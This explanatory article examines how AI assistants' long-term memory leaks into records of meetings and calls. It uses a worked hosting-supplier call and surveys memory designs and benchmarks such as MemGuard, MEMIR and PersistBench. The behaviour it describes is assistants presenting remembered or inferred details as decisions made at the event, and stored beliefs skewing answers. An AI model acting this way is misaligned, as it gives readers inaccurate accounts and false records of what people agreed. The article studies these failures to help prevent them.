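# Separating memory from the record of an event in AI assistants

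## What an event record is and how an assistant's memory gets into it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry information about their users from one conversation to the next. People also ask these assistants to write up meetings, phone calls and visits to the doctor. An *event record*, such as minutes, a call summary or a visit note, is a written account of what happened at one bounded event. It should be based on the *event evidence*, which is the material that comes from the event itself, such as the transcript, the recording, the slides people showed and the notes they took there. An assistant with long-term memory can also draw on its *persistent memory*, which is text about the user or past work that it stores and reuses in later conversations.

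*Remembered content* is a statement supported by persistent memory or retrieved files but not by the event evidence. *Inferred content* is a statement that nobody made at the event and that the assistant concluded from what people said or from other knowledge. *Blending* means presenting remembered or inferred content as something that happened at the event. The blended statement may well be true, but blending is still a fault because what it presents did not happen at the event.

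### What people use a record for

Many readers of a record were not at the event. A finance officer who missed a call, for instance, might pay the agreed sum given in its summary. Other readers were there but now remember the event differently, and they check the record to settle the matter. Some laws support this use. In the United Kingdom, for example, authenticated minutes of a directors' meeting are evidence of the proceedings, and the law presumes that those proceedings duly took place unless someone proves otherwise.

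People hold a helpful answer to a looser standard than a record of an event. Someone who asks an assistant for the hosting budget wants the right figure and rarely cares which conversation it came from. But if nobody mentioned that figure at a meeting, minutes saying the meeting approved it are false, even if the figure is correct.

Secretaries have long followed conventions about this. One of the best established comes from *Robert's Rules of Order*, an American manual of parliamentary procedure, which says that minutes should record what a meeting did, not what its members said. *Minutes*, a summary of the manual's twelfth edition on Jim Slaughter's website, opens with that rule. *“Full and Accurate” Minutes* (Allen, 2019) explains how it works in North Carolina, where the law requires local boards to keep "full and accurate" minutes. In *Maready v. City of Winston-Salem* (1996), the state's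 Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly, saying that minutes should cover such matters as motions, the people who made them, points of order and appeals. The court accepted minutes that noted only that there had been discussion at two closed sessions where a county board took no action.

The legislature later required boards to also keep a general account of each closed session, full enough to give an absent person "a reasonable understanding of what transpired". So the required detail varies with the occasion. But a board may amend approved minutes only to make them "speak the truth", as the court put it in a 1924 tax case that Allen describes. The commissioners in that case could correct minutes that misreported their vote, but if they really had voted for an unlawful tax, they could not amend the minutes to show a lawful one.

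Board approval can miss a false sentence in the minutes if it sounds plausible. New members may have to vote on minutes of a meeting they did not attend, and Allen advises them to approve the draft unless they have specific, reliable information that it is wrong.

Colleagues on a call with a supplier don't have to keep minutes of this kind, and most call summaries report some discussion as well as decisions. The convention is still useful to them because it separates what was done at a meeting from what a well-informed writer knows about its subject.

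### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep memory

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) separates three things that people call an AI system's memory. The first is some information from training, held in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which don't change during ordinary use. The second is the current input, including the conversation so far, which acts as a working memory of limited size. The third is stored outside the model in logs, profiles and document stores, and the product's software inserts selected parts of it into prompts. When an assistant mentions something from a chat last month, it is normally using this third kind.

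According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories, which the assistant wrote mostly in response to strong cues such as "remember that". A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads across many chats and synthesises a picture of the user. In 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. The process also updates these memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. This keeps the assistant from recommending restaurants in the wrong city, but if the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the same kind of update could record a trip that never took place.

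OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what memory can draw on, depending on the user's plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT selects what looks relevant to the request. A "Sources" list may appear under the reply, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor that shaped the response. Someone checking a call summary therefore cannot treat an empty list as proof that memory did not affect it.

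Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude now saves memory as individual topics during the conversation. An older version, which a small number of organisations still use, compiles a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Claude can also search old chats, and it shows those searches as steps with citations to the original conversations. Each project has its own memory, but Claude also uses the user's general memory there unless the user turns that off. Memory also feeds the documents that Claude drafts. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a user who plans a conference in chat and later asks for a budget and logistics document, for which Claude already has the headcount, the city and the speakers. This is convenient for a planning document but a hazard when the document is supposed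 to report one conversation.

Google's Gemini uses past chats to generate "personalised insights" (Google, *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). Eligible users can view and edit a memory summary, which sorts personal details into categories such as background, relationships, work and interests (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, 2026). Users can also connect apps like Gmail and Google Photos. Their emails and photos may exceed what the model can take in at once by orders of magnitude, so the system selects and condenses pieces of them into the model's working memory, a technique called "context packing" (Venkatachary, *Building Personal Intelligence*, 2026).

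The three products differ, but in each, software extracts facts and summaries from earlier material, stores them as text, and gives some of that text to the model when a new request arrives. The extraction prompt can be simple. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalisation over several sessions, it tells a model to produce granular facts about the user and a neutral summary of the chat, incorporating the previous summary. Each pass involves a choice about what mattered. Gaertner (2026) writes in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

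### One stream of text

In its simplest form, the input to the model is

prompt = memories + request

and when the request is for an event record, it has two parts of its own:

prompt = memories + instruction to write the record + event evidence

Products differ in where they put the memories. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on assistants' memory, uses reconstructions of the prompts behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. In the Claude reconstruction, the memories are inside the main system message, which holds the provider's standing instructions, and are presented as the assistant's own earlier observations. In the ChatGPT reconstruction, they are in a separate system message with its own heading. In the Gemini reconstruction, they are at the end of the system prompt.

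Headings and message boundaries mark off the memories, but the model receives them as more text. As Lin describes it, the model takes in one sequence of instructions, dialogue and retrieved content, and returns probabilities for the next token (a word or fragment of a word). A model can learn to follow the labels, but nothing in this calculation restricts the record to what is in the transcript. After the words "a budget of", for example, a figure from elsewhere in the prompt is a likely continuation, whether it comes from the call or from a chat in May.

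Other instructions discourage assistants from showing which statements come from memory. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want assistants to use memory, includes a sample prompt for ordinary personalisation. The prompt supplies the twenty memories most similar to the query, with an instruction to "integrate them into a coherent response" instead of listing them. The Claude reconstruction in *Hidden in Memory* lists attributional phrases that the model must not use. This can make sense in conversation, because an assistant that keeps announcing what it remembers soon becomes tiresome. But a record should mark remembered material, because its readers need to know which statements came from somewhere other than the event.

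Users can keep memory out of the record. Claude has a switch for a single chat, which the user must set before the first message, and ChatGPT offers an unpersonalised temporary chat. This is probably the safest choice for a bare record of a call. However, the writer loses some legitimate help, such as the correct spelling of names or the layout a manager prefers, and the setting doesn't keep out old documents that the user attaches with the transcript.

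### The call of 3 June

Suppose Priya, Omar and Lena hold a call on 3 June with a hosting supplier, a company that would run their systems on its servers. During the call, Priya says "we keep to the budget", and Lena says "someone needs to own the migration", meaning the move to the new servers. Nobody gives a figure for the budget or names an owner for the migration. Afterwards, one of the three gives an assistant the transcript and asks for a record of the call. The assistant's memory holds three items relevant to the call.

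| Subject | Event evidence | Persistent memory | Blended record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Priya: "we keep to the budget" | A €40,000 budget, from a chat in May | The team confirmed €40,000 |
| Migration | Lena: "someone needs to own the migration" | Omar ran the last migration | Omar will own the migration |
| Supplier | No remark about trust | Priya distrusts the supplier | No sentence of its own |

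A faithful record would include only that Priya said the team would keep to the budget, without giving a figure, and that Lena said someone needed to own the migration, but nobody took it on. The blended record contains two decisions, while strict minutes on the *Robert's Rules* model would contain none.

If the budget fell to €35,000 at the end of May, in a conversation the assistant never had access to, the record now shows the team agreeing to the old figure. It also assigns Omar a job that nobody on the call offered him and that he never accepted. If the supplier gets a copy, as often happens after a joint call, it learns a spending limit that nobody disclosed on the call.

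### Five forms of blending

The crudest form is *adding a fact* that appears nowhere in the event evidence, such as "the team noted that Omar ran the last migration." Anyone with the transcript can catch this, because a search for the subject finds nothing.

*Filling in a vague reference* is harder to catch. Priya did mention a budget, so a checker who looks up the topic finds a matching remark and may not notice that it gives no sum. Memory features exist partly to fill in such references. In OpenAI's announcement of its new memory, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and the assistant supplies the camera, the housing and the flashes from earlier chats. OpenAI describes an evaluation built on such cases, which rewards the model for using remembered context correctly. "The budget" is vague in the same way as "my setup", but while a user asking for shopping advice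 wants the details filled in, the reader of a record needs to see that the speaker left them out.

In *overwriting*, memory displaces something that people did say. The blended record overwrites Lena's remark, which established that the migration had no owner. The overwriting would be plainer if Priya had said "€35,000" on the call and the record had still given the old figure, €40,000. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes how a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it "retrieves more strongly".

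A record can also *assign words or tasks to the wrong person*. "The team confirmed" attributes one remark by Priya to three people, and Omar receives a task that nobody gave him. Omar's task mixes both kinds of content, since the assistant remembered that he ran the last migration and inferred that he would run this one. Google has seen a related confusion in testing. Venkatachary lists among Gemini's known problems that the model may mistake a family member's interests for the user's own, for instance when the user buys concert tickets for a brother. The list concerns recommendations and gives no rates, so it doesn't show how often models would mix people up this way in meeting minutes.

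Finally, memory can *affect what the record emphasises*. Knowing that Priya distrusts the supplier, the assistant might open the record with a passing question about outages, give it three sentences, and cover everything else in one. Every sentence could be accurate, so checking each one against the transcript will not reveal the distortion, which lies in the selection and order. Google calls a similar habit "tunnel vision" and gives the example of a trip to Australia that turns into a tour of coffee shops because the user likes them.

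A single sentence can combine several forms. For example, "the team confirmed €40,000" fills in a reference and attributes Priya's words to her colleagues. To avoid any of these forms, the assistant has to track which material came from the call. Psychologists call the human version of this ability *source monitoring*, which means judging where remembered information came from. It is much easier when a memory still has its *provenance*, a record of who made the statement, when, in which conversation, and how it has changed since. A stored line that reads only "hosting budget: €40,000" has lost most of its provenance.

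## Storing memories so that their sources survive

A line like "hosting budget: €40,000" usually starts with a source. Suppose the user told the assistant on 12 May, "Finance has pencilled in €40,000 for hosting." The chat log holds that sentence with its author and date. But on 3 June, the assistant works from a memory entry that software has made from the log in several steps. The table shows the sentence after each step, using invented entries.

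| Step | What the software does | Entry after the step | What the entry has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Picks facts out of the chat | Hosting budget is €40,000 | Finance as the origin, and "pencilled in" |
| Compress | Shortens the facts into a summary | Planning a hosting move on €40,000 | The budget as a statement of its own |
| Merge | Joins summaries of several chats | Planning a hosting move on €40,000; Omar ran the last migration | Which chat each fact came from |
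| Update | Revises the entry after a later chat | The same text, now dated 2 June | The May date |

Not every system takes all four steps, but a system that does tends to lose the speaker's identity at extraction, the event at merging, and the date at merging or updating.

### Where the speaker, the event and the date disappear

Some extraction software keeps track of who is speaking. In the memory system that *Selective Forgetting* (2026) describes, the extracting model receives each chat turn labeled "user" or "assistant". It takes facts about the user from user turns. It also takes facts about the user from assistant turns, if the assistant mentioned or confirmed them, along with the assistant's own factual claims and recommendations. These labels work for a chat between two parties, but if a user pastes in the transcript of a call between Priya, Omar and Lena, all three speakers' words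 get the same "user" label.

Extraction also removes qualifications. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) gives a case in which the modifier "trans" was in the original dialogue but not in the extracted fact. Extraction could drop "pencilled in" the same way and make a provisional figure look settled. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, point to two causes. The software extracts facts before anyone knows what they will be used for, so it can't tell which details will matter. It also usually extracts them only once, without a check, so a mistake may stay in memory for a long time.

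In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded every operation in four memory systems, and annotators traced 160 wrong answers back to the earliest operation that had caused each one. In Mem0, an open-source system that extracts and updates facts, extraction tended to keep general information about the user and drop fine detail. Updates sometimes gave an entry a new timestamp although its content had not changed. For an event record this is worse than having no date, because a May figure with a June timestamp looks as if it came from the June call. Deng and colleagues repaired some of the damage by using automatic tracing to find the faulty operations and rewriting only the prompts behind them, which raised Mem0's score on a set of questions about long dialogues from 59.08% to 66.70%.

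Merging is easiest to see in the cumulative summaries from *Tailored to you*, which ran for five daily sessions. If Cₙ is the transcript of day n and Sₙ the summary written after it, then

S₁ = summarise(C₁)

Sₙ = summarise(Sₙ₋₁, Cₙ)

The model uses the first transcript only once, to write the first summary. By the fifth session, a remark from day one has passed through four summaries, and the model wrote the last three without access to the original remark. The prompt contains no instruction to record the date, speaker or session, so these details survive only if the model happens to include them. The study measured how people responded to personalisation and doesn't report how often the summaries lost a remark's origin.

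Repeatedly rewriting memories can make them less useful. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without memory, and revise those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved little more than half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, so the rewriting caused the damage. These lessons were about problem-solving, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much rewriting would damage memories of personal facts, but those memories could lose conditions and exceptions in the same way. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw episodes as evidence and summarising them only selectively.

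Other designs already do some of this. *Eywa* (2026) describes a system that stores the raw conversation first and checks each extracted fact against it before accepting the fact as memory. The system in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) keeps summaries for speed and has a slower path for questions the summaries can't answer. A routing prompt lets the system answer from the summaries alone only when they explicitly contain the answer. That rule is sensible for answering questions, but it would not help with the call of 3 June. "Hosting budget is €40,000" explicitly answers "What is the budget?", so the system would stop there and not find out that the figure dates from May.

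### Separate stores for facts, events and procedures

In *MEMGUARD*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many wrong answers begin with a badly written memory. They sampled 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems had given on LoCoMo, a set of long dialogues with questions about them, and had GPT-5.2 label the cause of each. For questions that the dialogue didn't answer, where the system should have declined to respond, GPT-5.2 attributed 97.7% of the errors to writing, meaning that something unsupported or overgeneralised had entered the memory. It attributed 63.8% of the errors on answerable questions to retrieval.

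The 97.7% figure is probably too high. For an unanswerable question, the labelling procedure first searches the whole memory store for an entry that might have prompted the answer, "even if that entry is fabricated, inferred, or only loosely related". If it finds one, it attributes the error to writing without checking retrieval or the answering model. A large store of entries about the same people will often contain a loosely related entry. Human checkers agreed with 93% of the detailed labels, but that doesn't remove the bias if they applied the same rules in the same order.

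An event record that gives a budget figure nobody mentioned on the call resembles an answer to an unanswerable question, because a stored entry makes the missing figure seem available. Ha and colleagues found a related pattern in 66.6% of the unanswerable cases, where weakly grounded memories of different kinds had made the question seem answerable.

They attribute much of the trouble to storing different kinds of memory together. In their example, the memory holds a medical fact (ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma), an event (a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better) and a rule (recommend common painkillers for headaches). If the software generalises the event into "ibuprofen is effective for headaches", the assistant may recommend it to someone with asthma. Software could similarly turn the record of an event, "On 12 May the user said Finance had pencilled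 in €40,000", into a lasting fact, "the hosting budget is €40,000".

MemGuard has separate stores for facts, events and procedures. A model splits each conversation into small entries, gives each entry exactly one type and checks once for anything it missed. It then compares each new entry with up to 20 similar ones in the same store and decides whether to add it, update an old entry or skip it. Because updates stay within one store, an event can't overwrite a fact. Links between entries preserve connections across stores, and at retrieval the system estimates which stores are relevant to the question.

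On HaluMem, a benchmark for errors in memory systems, MemGuard scored 89.53% for avoiding invented memories during extraction, against 61.86% for the best rival. But MemGuard ran on GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge, while the rivals' published results used GPT-4o in both roles. When Ha and colleagues ran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data, it scored 74.53%, which cuts its lead from about 28 points to about 13.

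Cleaner storage did not always produce better answers. MemOS, a rival system, answered 67.23% of the HaluMem questions correctly, against 59.50% for MemGuard. It also led by 77.8% to 60.0% on LongMemEval, a test of memory across many chat sessions, and the two were almost level on LoCoMo. MemGuard did best on LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which test whether a system will decline to answer without evidence, as a record writer must when a speaker leaves out a figure. It scored 89.46% on these, against 68.83% for A-Mem, the only rival with a result.

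MemGuard is also slow to store memories, taking 17.8 seconds on average for ten entries, whereas MemOS took about 0.2. On PerLTQA, another set of questions about personal histories, separating the stores alone lowered accuracy from 76.30% to 69.71%, because related evidence was now in different places. Adding routing and links raised it to 79.44%.

The design also gives event records no separate field for the speaker or the source passage. Each record consists of a title, details, a type and a timestamp, so the speaker and passage are saved only if the model happens to write them into the details.

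### Claims that must point to a passage

MEMIR, a design by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, makes that passage compulsory. It borrows the idea of source monitoring from psychology and builds it into the format of the store. Writing a memory takes three steps:

1. Software groups the dialogue into pages and cuts the pages into *spans*, which preserve the original words.
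2. A model extracts *cues* from the spans. These are names and other references, times, and topics, and they help the system find things later.
3. A model writes *claims*, which are statements of fact based on the page and its cues.

Every cue and every claim x has to satisfy the condition

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

where S is the set of all spans and sup(x) is the set of spans that support x. In words, everything the model writes must have some support, and the support must consist of original wording. One claim cannot serve as the support for another. This rules out a chain like the one in *Tailored to you*, where each summary rests on the one before.

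The system treats only claims as facts. If a search finds a span or a cue, the system follows its link to a claim, and discards any span or cue that has no such link. It bundles each claim with its supporting spans and cues, ranks the bundles, and has a model choose a few and mark each as direct or supporting evidence. The answering model receives the chosen claims with their evidence and times, and an instruction to reply "insufficient evidence" if they don't settle the question.

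Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a plan first set for 3 PM and later moved to 4 PM. A search finds both times. MEMIR selects the 4 PM claim as direct evidence, adds the reason for the change and keeps the 3 PM claim only as history. The claim about the May budget would likewise come with the sentence "Finance has pencilled in €40,000 for hosting" and a time cue for 12 May, so a model writing up the June call would at least have evidence that the figure came from elsewhere.

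MEMIR was tested on LoCoMo and on BEAM-100K, which has 20 dialogues of 100,000 tokens each and 400 questions in ten categories. A language model scored the answers out of 100. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Test and category | MEMIR | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo: one fact needed | 89.5 | 87.4 (SimpleMem) |
| LoCoMo: several facts combined | 70.2 | 74.8 (NEMORI) |
| LoCoMo: time | 84.6 | 80.7 (SimpleMem) |
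| LoCoMo: open-domain | 61.9 | 60.4 (MemoryOS) |
| BEAM-100K: summarisation | 36.8 | 31.7 (NEMORI) |
| BEAM-100K: abstention | 37.5 | 25.0 (NEMORI) |
| BEAM-100K: contradictions | 32.3 | 20.6 (SimpleMem) |
| BEAM-100K: average of all ten | 48.3 | 40.7 (SimpleMem) |

MEMIR led in every BEAM-100K category, but four rivals did better on LoCoMo questions that combine several facts. With the larger GPT-4.1, it still trailed on those questions, by 71.7 to 75.2. Jin and colleagues explain that MEMIR organises the evidence but leaves the answering model to reason across claims. This matters for event records because even a short summary of a call combines many remarks.

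The summarisation and abstention scores are the most relevant to writing records, and both are low. A BEAM-100K category has 40 questions on average, so a few answers can change a score noticeably. The scores also depend heavily on the model. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, summarisation fell to 19.8 and abstention to 15.0.

The condition on claims guarantees that a claim has a pointer, but not that the passage supports the claim. A model could write "the team confirmed a €40,000 budget" and point to Priya's "we keep to the budget", which would satisfy the formula. *Eywa* also notes that "Provenance establishes source support, not external truth." A claim can match its source and still be false, for example if Finance pencilled in the wrong number.

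### Answers that cite only what the system opened

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) attaches three things to each stored item: its origin (for example a dialogue, a document or an inference), a creation time that never changes, and a pointer back to the raw material, if necessary through intermediate summaries. The fixed time would prevent the redating that Deng and colleagues saw in Mem0. The system adds new events to a timeline instead of replacing old ones, so a correction leaves the earlier version in place.

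The system answers questions under what Zhu and Wu call a *citation lock*. It may cite only items it actually opened, and at least one cited item must support each claim in the answer. If the system can't meet both conditions, it must decline to answer.

Software can enforce C ⊆ O by giving the model no means of citing an unopened item. But deciding whether a cited item supports a claim requires a judgement about meaning, which the model can get wrong. Zhu and Wu therefore claim too much when they say that this constraint structurally excludes fabrication.

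The lock has a more basic problem when used for event records. Suppose the assistant opens the May entry and writes "the budget is €40,000" in the record of the call, citing that entry. The sentence passes the lock because the entry supports the figure, but nobody gave the figure on the call. A lock for event records would have to let the system cite only evidence from the event.

Agent Zero Memory answered 95.60% of LongMemEval questions and 93.60% of LoCoMo questions correctly, 0.73 and 1.10 points ahead of the best competing systems. The competing systems' scores come from their own publications, which used different judges and prompts, so leads this small may mean little. Zhu and Wu also didn't test the system without the lock, so we can't tell from the scores how much the lock contributes.

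MemGuard, MEMIR and Agent Zero Memory were tested on question answering, not on event records. In those tests, a fact from an old conversation is often the right answer. A system could score perfectly by recalling €40,000 whenever someone asks about the budget, and still put that figure in the record of a call where nobody mentioned it. Even BEAM-100K's summarisation questions, which cover the conversation history, don't require a system to keep one event separate from everything else it remembers.

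### How one blended record supports the next

An assistant's own writing can also become memory. Suppose it writes "the team confirmed €40,000" in the record of 3 June, and the memory software saves that sentence. In July the three colleagues hold another call and again mention "the budget" without a figure. The assistant now finds two entries for €40,000, one from a chat in May and one from the June meeting. The June entry looks like independent confirmation, but the assistant copied the figure from the May entry, and the team never confirmed it.

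MEMIR's condition on claims would not necessarily stop this. Its spans preserve the wording of the interaction history. If that history includes the assistant's own record, then "the team confirmed €40,000" counts as original wording and can support a claim.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, studied what happens once an error has entered memory. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, replaced the assistant's third answer with a wrong one and followed the error for the next 12 turns. A wrong answer can affect later ones if the software saves it to memory or if the user bases the next question on it. They ran each conversation in four versions, with the error entering by both routes, by each one alone or by neither.

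When the error entered by both routes, it raised the share of replies containing it on the next turn by 58 percentage points for one model (Qwen2.5-7B) and 64 points for another (OLMo3-7B). Twelve turns after the wrong answer, the effect had shrunk to 4 and 7 points. But an error that had dropped out of the conversation could still be in memory, and a direct question could bring it back. Saving the error to memory had a more lasting effect than the user's follow-up questions.

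Repairs showed the same difference. In the Qwen model, correcting only the conversation removed 27.5% of the error's remaining effect, correcting only the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. By analogy, if a user corrects the invented confirmation in the June record, the saved copy can still turn up in July.

Xiao and colleagues also compared two kinds of store. The error gradually faded when the software kept rewriting a single memory, but it stayed when each exchange had its own entry. This result can be reconciled with Zhang and colleagues' advice to keep raw episodes, because rewriting gradually removes sound evidence as well as mistakes. A store that keeps its entries intact therefore needs a way to mark an entry as wrong or out of date.

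The experiment is limited because the researchers planted the errors themselves, used small answering models, and analyzed only the 125 and 120 conversations in which the error had reached memory and the correct answer had left memory free of the error. The experiment measures how long an error lasts after an assistant saves it, but not how often assistants save their own blended records.

### What the entry for the €40,000 budget must contain

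In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a stored memory should record when the system created or updated it, what evidence supported it, whether that evidence still holds and whether later information has replaced it. They also propose distinguishing raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. None of the seven memory systems they compare, including Mem0 and MemGPT, fully handles conflicts between memories or fully checks memories against evidence.

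An entry for the May budget that meets these requirements looks like the one below. It has separate fields for the speaker and the exact words because an event record depends on who said what.

| Field | Entry for the budget |
|---|---|
| Claim | The hosting budget is €40,000 |
| Exact words | "Finance has pencilled in €40,000 for hosting" |
| Speaker | The user, reporting what Finance had decided |
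| Date of the statement | 12 May |
| Conversation | Chat with the assistant on 12 May, with a link to the message |
| Kind | Extracted from a statement, not inferred |
| Last edited | 2 June, wording only |
| Derived from another entry | No |
| Replaced by | Nothing known |

The conversation field matters most for the record of 3 June, because a writer, human or machine, can compare it with the event being recorded. The entry comes from a chat on 12 May and the record is about a call on 3 June, so the figure is remembered content and doesn't belong among the things said on the call. A date alone would be weaker evidence, because the user could have had a private chat with the assistant on the day of the call. The entry also needs separate dates for the statement and the last edit. With only one date field, the edit on 2 June could overwrite the May date.

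The field for derived entries deals with the July problem. If the software saves "the team confirmed €40,000" from the June record, the new entry should link to the May entry and list the assistant as the author of the sentence. A later writer can then see that both entries rest on one remark in a chat. This works only if the assistant tracked its sources while writing the June record, because the memory software can't reconstruct missing links.

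Even a complete entry omits what the assistant never learned. The assistant had no access to the conversation about the cut to €35,000, so the "Replaced by" field is still "Nothing known". But the entry shows that the figure was provisional and three weeks old by the time of the call, which is reason enough to check with Finance before anyone relies on it.

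## Choosing which memories reach the assistant

A complete entry for the May budget gives the assistant a chance to notice that the figure did not come from the call of 3 June, but it would be safer to keep the entry out of the prompt while the assistant writes the record. The software that fills the prompt controls this, and it has five main options.

| Option | Which of the three memories reach the assistant |
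|---|---|
| All memories in the prompt | The budget, Omar's last migration and Priya's distrust of the supplier |
| Similarity search | The budget and Omar's last migration, since the call covers both subjects, and probably Priya's distrust |
| Selection by a second model | All three if the model picks whatever is relevant to the call; none if it holds back every statement about the project |
| Memory limited to a project | Whatever came from chats in that project, so probably the budget |
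| No memory | None |

Putting every memory in the prompt is simple, and the assistant can't miss one it needs, but it also makes every memory available for every task. Project memory keeps out the user's holiday plans, but a hosting project would still include both the May chat and the June call.

### Why the May budget passes a similarity search

For a similarity search, software converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. If m is a memory, q is the request and e is the function that produces embeddings, the software passes on m when

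cos(e(m), e(q)) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

Filtering memories by score can keep a nut allergy out of an answer about spreadsheets. It works poorly for the record of 3 June because the May chat and the June call are about the same subject. The memory "Hosting budget is €40,000" will score high against a transcript in which Priya mentions the budget on a call with a hosting supplier. The formula has no term for the event at which someone made a statement, so a remark from the call and the same remark from three weeks earlier get about the same score. A higher threshold doesn't solve this, since it removes the least similar memories first. The team's preferred layout for call summaries, which the writer could properly use, would probably be removed before the budget.

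*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes hard cases of this kind. It tests for *over-personalisation*, the use of personal information that an answer doesn't need, with 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 users in LoCoMo. Of these, 318 are on topics unrelated to the user's interests, and 100 are "baiting" questions, which look related to something in memory but aren't about it. The rest test whether the assistant defers too much to the user (400 questions) or gives near-identical answers to different questions (882).

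On the baiting questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.6 out of 100 without memory, 59.0 with a plain similarity search and 36.6 with MemOS. But MemOS was also the best of the four memory systems at recalling facts from LoCoMo, so a system can be good at finding memories and still make their misuse worse. The memories retrieved for baiting questions were close in meaning to the questions. In one system, MemU, their average similarity was about 80%, high enough to pass many thresholds.

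Across six models and four memory systems, each model's overall score was 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without it. Hu and colleagues also measured *attention*, the weights that control how much each piece of the input contributes to the model's next step. After they corrected for length, memories received on average more than twice as much attention as the user's question. This fits the idea that models rely too heavily on whatever the search returns, although a high attention weight doesn't prove that a memory changed the answer. The ratio could also differ when the request includes an hour of transcript instead of one short question.

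### How often unrelated memories leak into answers

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested putting all memories in the prompt. Their benchmark, *PersistBench*, published at the ICML machine learning conference, has 500 samples, each with a question and between 4 and 16 memories. Of the samples, 200 test for *cross-domain leakage*, where a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. Another 200 test whether stored beliefs make the model agree with the user when it should answer objectively. The remaining 100 are controls that the model can answer well only by using memory.

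The samples are deliberately hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions and memories, a search program tried them on three models, and Gemini then varied the ones that caused the most failures. The researchers tested the best candidates on three other models, and human annotators checked every remaining sample. For leakage, this reduced 875 candidates to 200. The results therefore show how models handle difficult cases but don't measure how often leakage occurs in ordinary use.

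A judge model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scores each answer from 1 (no harmful leakage) to 5 (leakage dominates the answer), and a score of 3 or more is a failure. Each model answers each leakage question three times and fails the sample if any of the three answers fails. If every answer has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of failing the sample is

1 − (1 − p)³

For p = 20%, this is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49%. In practice, the three answers to a question tend to fail together, which makes the increase smaller. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failed on 19.5% of single answers and 38% of samples.

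Across 18 models, the median failure rate for leakage was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Someone who asks for a record usually gets one answer, so the median rate for single answers, 28%, is more relevant.

| Model | Leakage in a single answer | Leakage in any of three answers | Failures where memory was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
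| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 13.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 55.0% | 86.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 76.0% | 91.0% | 12.0% |

GPT-4o leaks little, but it also fails on more than half of the tasks that need memory, so it may just be using memory very little. Claude Opus 4.5 uses memory well and still leaks fairly rarely. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect, with less leakage in Kimi-K2 and more in Qwen3.

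The judge is somewhat too strict. In a check of 52 leakage answers, it failed 25, while a human annotator failed 20, including 17 of the same answers. But the ranking of models looks sound, because human preferences among eight of them correlated strongly with the judge's results.

The percentages also may not hold for models released since mid-2026. The newest model Pulipaka and colleagues tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed 64% of a smaller set of 50 leakage samples, no better than Gemini 3 Pro on the full set. A follow-up study from August 2026 used no newer models.

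The failure rate was even higher for stored beliefs than for leakage, with a median of 97.8%. In one sample, an engineer asks in neutral terms what a proposal for a team's workflow should include. The stored memories include the engineer's dislike of daily stand-up meetings, and models endorse that view. Priya's distrust of the supplier could similarly affect the emphasis of a call record.

### Six ways a memory gets into the wrong answer

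Pulipaka and colleagues sort the leakage samples into six patterns.

| Pattern | How the memory gets in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and identity injection | The user's values shape a neutral task | A user who thinks modern music corrupts young people gets moralising advice for a story about a musician |
| Direct retrieval trigger | The request repeats a phrase from memory | A friend asks for space in the words an ex-partner once used, and the model advises as if for a break-up |
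| Context bridging | One word links two subjects | A request for deep-sea documentaries brings up the user's fear of deep water |
| Over-personalisation | Private details become suggestions or decoration | Conversation starters for a party feature the user's Lego models |
| Thematic bridging | A broad theme links two subjects | A question about welfare policy brings up the user's brother, who borrows money for rent |
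| Parallel world | The model gives the user's traits to someone else | A punk musician in a comic gets the user's corporate career |

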